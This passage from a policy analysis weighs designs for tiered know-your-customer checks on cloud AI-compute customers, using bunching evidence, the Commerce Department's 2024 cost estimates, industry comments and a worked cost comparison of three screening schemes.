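The evidence from banks and employers applies least to customers with something to hide. A bank stays below a boundary to save compliance costs, and crosses it when growth is worth more than the savings. For a front company that would lose everything if the provider found its real owner, no number of extra hours makes the check worthwhile. It also doesn't want to use less compute, so it is likely to split its use or lie. Honest customers who stay below the boundary to save money make such a company harder to spot, and a provider shouldn't treat a total of 1.98 million hours as evidence of anything by itself.

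### Softening the step

A provider can make the boundary less abrupt in several ways. Four of them change how many hours an honest customer would give up to avoid the check, using the same $50,000 cost and 50 cents an hour:

| Design | Most hours an honest customer would give up |
|---|---|
| One check costing $50,000 at 2 million hours | 100,000 |
| Five smaller checks costing $10,000 each, at 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2 million | 20,000 |
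| Duties costing 10 cents for each hour above 2 million, up to $50,000 | None |
| One check at 2 million, plus the same check for a random tenth of customers between 1 and 2 million | 90,000 |
| One check at an unpublished point between 1.5 and 2.5 million | None |

Several small steps don't stop bunching, since a customer can stop below any of the five. But each customer loses at most a fifth as much, and the provider learns something about the customer before it gets near the top step. However, customers and analysts have to keep track of five sets of duties. France has instead reduced its number of thresholds. According to Mikayelyan and colleagues, a 2019 law that tried to soften the effects of thresholds grouped them at 11, 50 and 250 employees and abolished others, including one at 25 that concerned bank accounts for meal vouchers.

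**Duties that grow with use** remove the notch, because an extra hour worth 50 cents never adds more than 10 cents in compliance costs. This works well for duties that can increase in small steps, such as how often a customer has to update its records or how many of its jobs the provider reviews. It works badly for the most important parts of the check. A provider can't partly verify a beneficial owner, and a customer slightly over the line would face questions too light to reveal much.

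**An unpublished boundary** works because customers don't know where to stop. If the boundary could be anywhere in a range of 1 million hours, each extra hour adds a one-in-a-million chance of a $50,000 check, an expected cost of 5 cents. Announcing the range but not the boundary is fairer than complete secrecy, but customers still can't tell whether the provider applied the boundary honestly or moved it to catch a company it disliked. To prevent this, an auditor could draw the boundary at random and keep it. Customers would gradually learn it by sharing their experiences, so the auditor would have to draw a new one from time to time. The provider would also have to stop warning customers at 80 percent of the boundary, because the warnings reveal where it is. Secrecy suits a provider's own policy better than a law, since companies need to know in advance what the law requires.

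Random checks below the boundary matter little to an honest customer but much more to one that has divided its use among five accounts of between 1 and 2 million hours each. If the provider checks a tenth of such accounts every year, it has a 41 percent chance of picking at least one of the five, and a good investigation of one may lead to the others. The customer could avoid these checks by splitting its use into accounts below the range that the provider samples. Choosing accounts at random also avoids guessing from nationality, but analysts spend time on customers who are nearly all harmless, some of whom will resent the intrusion. The five smaller checks and the unpublished boundary could also catch some accounts that the provider has failed to link, but a customer could escape both by keeping each account below 1.2 million hours.

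A **look-back period** sets how long a customer has to be over the threshold before its duties begin. France used to count a company as over the threshold after 12 months with at least 50 employees in the previous three years. Since 2020, most duties have begun only after five consecutive years. In the tax returns, for every 100 companies with 48 or 49 employees, there were 39 with 50 or 51 in 2016 and 52 in 2022. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the new rule may have made employers less anxious and therefore more honest. But the ratio began rising before 2020, and they note that employers have also received an official headcount since 2018, which may have led them to correct their own counts. The payroll data show no change from the new rule.

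Measuring use over a long period lets a customer cross the boundary briefly without triggering checks, and in the cloud a brief crossing may be the whole training run. US bank rules use shorter periods, but these have weaknesses too. Alvero and colleagues report that stress tests use a bank's average assets over four quarters, while the cap on card fees uses its assets at the end of the year. Oversight by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau uses the lowest of four quarters. If a cloud provider did the same, a customer could avoid checks indefinitely by staying below the boundary for one quarter a year.

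Keeping customers in the higher tier for a year after they cross a boundary, as suggested earlier, makes crossing more expensive. If that year cost a customer another $30,000, the customer would give up as many as 160,000 hours to stay below the boundary.

**An anti-splitting rule** would let the provider add together any use that a customer had divided to avoid a check, even if no ownership test connected the accounts. It could also make deliberate splitting a reason to refuse service. The US cash rule described earlier adds up deposits made on behalf of the same person, whoever brings them to the bank. Proving why a cloud customer divided its work is difficult, because companies use two providers in case one fails, and universities give each laboratory its own account. The provider would need evidence of intent, such as a customer opening a new account each time an old one nears the threshold.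 A customer that spread its use among several providers from the first day would leave no such evidence in any one provider's records.

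## What tiering would cost and how much it would cover

Random checks, extra steps and secret boundaries all take up analysts' time. Before paying for any of them, a provider needs to know how much its checks cover and what they cost, and it can measure coverage in three ways:

- the share of its *customers* that it checks closely
- the share of its *compute* that those customers use
- the share of *risky activity* that goes through their accounts, meaning the use that the checks exist to stop

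Suppose a provider rents out 320,000 H100s all year to 10,000 customers:

| Size of customer | Customers | H100s they rent in total | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 926 H100s | 10 | 256,000 | 80 percent |
| 46 to 926 H100s | 240 | 48,000 | 15 percent |
| Fewer than 46 H100s | 9,750 | 16,000 | 5 percent |

The numbers are invented, though the top row is about a twenty-fifth of the earlier worldwide estimate. The size limits match boundaries of 2 million and 100,000 H100-hours in 90 days.

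If the provider closely checks only its ten largest customers, it covers 0.1 percent of customers and 80 percent of compute. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would instead have verified only foreign customers. If the ten largest customers were American and two-thirds of the others were foreign, the provider would verify 67 percent of its customers, who would use only about 13 percent of its compute.

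Nobody knows how risky activity is spread among customers. Checking the ten largest customers would cover 80 percent of the risk if every hour of compute were equally likely to be part of something dangerous, but only 0.1 percent if every customer were equally likely to be dangerous. Training powerful models is closer to the first case, and harms that need little compute are closer to the second. Coverage could be even lower if dangerous customers deliberately stayed below the boundary. The share of risk covered is the measure that matters, but a provider will probably report the shares of compute and customers covered, because it can measure those from its own records.

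The burden has several parts too:

Burden = (customers in each tier × cost per check, added up over the tiers) + fixed systems + delay + lost business

### The official estimate

When it published its proposal, the Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that the whole industry would spend between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

The range is wide mainly because the Department didn't know how many firms the rule would cover. The low figure starts from 25 core cloud providers. The high figure adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, although the Department thought most of them didn't resell cloud computing.

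The Department assumed that an employee would take 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer, at a cost of about $39. Its low estimate assumes that 20 firms each check 100 new accounts a year, and its high estimate assumes that 1,837 firms each check 1,000.

The high total is about $93,000 per firm. Customer checks make up $39,000 of that. Another $40,000 pays for managers and lawyers to revise the firm's written programme three times a year, which costs the same however many customers the firm has. On these figures, a tiered rule that excused 99 percent of customers from checks would save a firm about 40 percent of its costs.

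The Department said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits. It considered exempting small firms but rejected the idea because attackers could use an unregulated small provider to reach the rest of the network.

### What cloud companies said about the cost

The i2Coalition, a trade body for internet infrastructure firms whose members are mostly small or medium-sized, thought the estimate far too low. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), it argued that the Department's definition of a cloud service better fits a census category with more than 17,000 firms. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The Department had allowed about two weeks of a manager's time to develop one.

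The i2Coalition also cited a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. If each check in the Department's high estimate cost that much, the total would rise from $171.7 million to between $1.0 billion and $8.4 billion a year.

Neither price is a good guide to every customer. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks and so gains if reviews look expensive, but its figures are plausible for banks. Most of the banks conducted 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had between 500 and 3,000 staff working on them. Even a bank that conducted 4,000 reviews with 500 staff would complete only eight per employee per month. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, each of those reviews costs about $1,040.

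But a bank also has to ask where a customer's money comes from and monitor the customer's transactions, which the January 2024 proposal didn't require of cloud providers. Twenty minutes is probably enough to check one person's passport, but it isn't enough to find out who owns a holding company in Luxembourg.

Penalties also give providers a reason to spend more on checks. The law firm DWT reports that a violation could have cost a provider $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and that wilful violations could have led to up to 20 years in prison. A provider facing a $250,000 penalty would gain by spending $500 on a check instead of $39 if the better check cut its chance of a penalty by 0.2 percentage points. The i2Coalition expected cautious firms to demand extensive documents from everyone because the proposal had no safe harbour (a set of steps that would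 guarantee compliance).

### Privacy and effectiveness

The i2Coalition objected on privacy grounds that law-abiding people have good reasons to withhold their names and addresses. Some want to avoid unwanted contact or identity theft. Others live under repressive governments and rely on services that hide their identity. If providers had to verify these customers, some would give false information and others would stop using the services. The i2Coalition also feared that the proposal could reach blogs and online photo storage.

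The i2Coalition, a trade body, has commercial reasons to raise these concerns, but they are reasonable, and tiers based on accelerator use would address most of them. A blog uses no accelerators, and the 9,750 small customers in the example would never have to send a passport. The other 250 would have to reveal their owners, information the i2Coalition describes as highly sensitive for a business.

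The i2Coalition also doubted that checks would work. It quoted a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. The committee warned that checks could do "more harm than good", because criminals would buy more stolen identities to get around them. The i2Coalition added that firms would have less money for the teams that detect attacks as they happen.

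This is strong evidence against relying on identity checks to stop hackers. It has much less bearing on a customer who wants 2,000 accelerators, because a stolen credit card won't pay for those and sales staff will want to speak to the buyer.

The i2Coalition joined other associations in a letter urging the Department to reconsider, but its own filing doesn't oppose every kind of check. In that filing, the coalition asked the Department to work with industry on standards for judging how risky a service is, and the first factor it suggested was the service's computing power.

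### Would customers move to foreign clouds?

The i2Coalition expected the proposal to drive customers to non-US providers, which would ask fewer questions and could charge less because their costs were lower, but it gave no data to support this.

The closest evidence is the shift in demand for advanced chips from China to Southeast Asia, where, according to the National Law Review, companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Large AI customers can evidently rent abroad when they have to. But those customers had lost legal access to the chips altogether, and a request for documents is a much weaker reason to move.

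A check that costs a customer $50,000 adds 0.5 percent to a $10 million bill. Switching to a foreign provider would be worthwhile only if that provider nearly matched the current one on quality and price. Someone who pays $50 a month and has little data to move could switch in an evening. The i2Coalition's claim is therefore more convincing for small customers, whom the 2024 proposal would have checked but a tiered scheme would mostly exempt.

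The remote access rule has since made foreign clouds less useful for avoiding customer checks, because chip suppliers have to ask data centres abroad who owns their customers. Most foreign providers that buy American chips would therefore ask a Chinese-owned company about its owners. They would ask a German company too, but once it had shown that it had no parent in a restricted country, the rule would limit only the compute it used for covered companies. Jones Day notes that this includes training models for them or supplying models to them.

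The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, so it evidently expects some business to move. The customers who leave may be the ones a provider most needs to check, since a company hiding its owner has far more reason to leave than one that only wants to avoid paperwork. The provider's records would then show fewer suspicious customers, but the risk would only have moved to another provider.

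### Three designs for the same customers

The provider with 10,000 customers could check them in three ways. It could investigate everyone fully, investigate only customers above 2 million H100-hours in 90 days, or use three tiers, with verification starting at 100,000 hours. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- A full check costs $4,500, the top of the bank survey's range. At the earlier rate of 20 full checks a year, an analyst would cost $90,000 a year.
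- Verifying a customer's identity and owners costs $500, the bottom of the survey's range, and takes a ninth as long as a full check.
- Comparing a small customer's name with sanctions lists costs $1.
- The provider checks each customer once a year.
- Written procedures cost $40,000 a year, as in the Department's high estimate.
- New signup systems cost $1 million, spread over five years. The provider needs them for the first and third designs.
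- Half of the risky activity is spread in proportion to compute and half in proportion to the number of customers.
- No customer leaves, splits its use or cuts it to avoid a check.

| | Full check for everyone | One high boundary | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checks a year | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Verifications a year | None | None | 240 |
| Customers covered | 100 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent fully, 2.5 percent at least verified |
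| Compute covered | 100 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent fully, 95 percent at least verified |
| Risky activity covered | 100 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent fully, 49 percent at least verified |
| Cost of checks | $45 million | $45,000 | $175,000 |
| Fixed costs | $240,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| Total cost a year | $45.2 million | $85,000 | $415,000 |
| Analysts needed | 500 | 1, part-time | 2 |

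Covering a customer means looking at it, and a front company with good papers could still pass every check in the table.

Three tiers cost nearly five times as much as one high boundary and cover another 9 percent of the risky activity. Most of the extra money goes to signup systems. The provider also gets a screened name for every customer, which would help the police after an incident but isn't counted in the coverage figures.

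Checking everyone would cost more than 100 times as much as using three tiers, but the provider could afford it, since the cost is only 0.3 percent of the $14 billion a year it would earn at $5 an hour per H100. Staffing, small accounts and delays are more serious problems. The provider would have to find 500 analysts. A full check also costs as much as 900 hours on an H100, so the provider would lose money on anyone who rented a single accelerator for less than about five weeks. At the speed of the fastest banks in the survey, a student who wanted one accelerator for an afternoon would wait a month.

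If the provider had ten analysts check every customer, each customer would get less than two hours of attention. At 20 full checks a year, each check gets about 90 hours.

These results depend heavily on the price of a check. If an adequate check cost the Department's $39, the provider could check everyone for $630,000 a year, and a complicated set of tiers would hardly be worth the trouble. Software may lower the price. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the document review for chip exports. The results also depend on the number of small customers. With 100,000 of them, checking everyone would cost about $450 million a year, while the cost of three tiers would rise by only about $90,000.

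In the cheaper designs, lost business could cost the provider more than everything else combined. A customer renting 200 H100s pays $8.8 million a year, about 21 times the annual cost of the three-tier scheme, so the provider might regret adopting the scheme if even one such customer left because of the paperwork. The loss would be much smaller if accelerators were scarce, because the provider could rent the same chips to someone else.

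Customers have costs too. If a close check costs a large customer $50,000, as assumed earlier, the ten largest would together spend $500,000, more than the provider spends on the three-tier scheme.

### Who gains and who loses

Any design with high fixed costs gives large providers an advantage over small ones. The $240,000 a year in the table is 1.1 percent of revenue for a provider with 500 H100s and about 0.002 percent for the larger provider in the example. Large providers also have lawyers and sales staff who already know their biggest customers.

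Small providers do best under one high boundary. A provider with 500 H100s can't have a customer using 926, so it would never have to carry out a full check based on its own usage figures. That would make it attractive to customers who split their use across providers. The Department refused to exempt small firms for a similar reason. Shared systems would be a better way to help. The 2024 proposal would have let a reseller adopt the identification programme of the provider whose capacity it sold. That would not have helped small providers with their own machines, but they could jointly pay a contractor to verify their customers.

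Universities benefit from tiers if the provider treats each university as a single customer. In the earlier example of a university with 40 laboratories, verifying the university once would cost the provider $500, while full checks on 40 separate accounts would cost $180,000.

**Start-ups** pay little while they are small, but their compliance costs jump when they grow past a tier boundary. The jump is proportionally larger if the boundary is low. A $50,000 compliance cost adds 0.5 percent to the cost of 2 million H100-hours but 10 percent to the cost of 100,000, so only light duties make sense at the lower boundary. A start-up with an impatient investor may care more about waiting a month for approval than about the added cost.

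A regulator with few staff probably gains the most from a high boundary. The Department of Commerce budgeted $409,200 a year to review 500 notifications from providers, which at its hourly rate pays for 4,000 hours, or two full-time employees. That was too little even for 500 notifications, since the Department's own formula, with two people spending ten hours each on every notification, comes to $1.02 million. The same 4,000 hours would allow about two hours per firm for the 1,837 firms in the high estimate, or 14 minutes per firm for the i2Coalition's figure of 17,000.

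If providers reported only customers above 2 million H100-hours, the earlier estimate suggests they would send about 240 files a year worldwide. The same two employees could then spend more than 16 hours on each, enough to read the file and question its weak points but not to repeat the provider's investigation.
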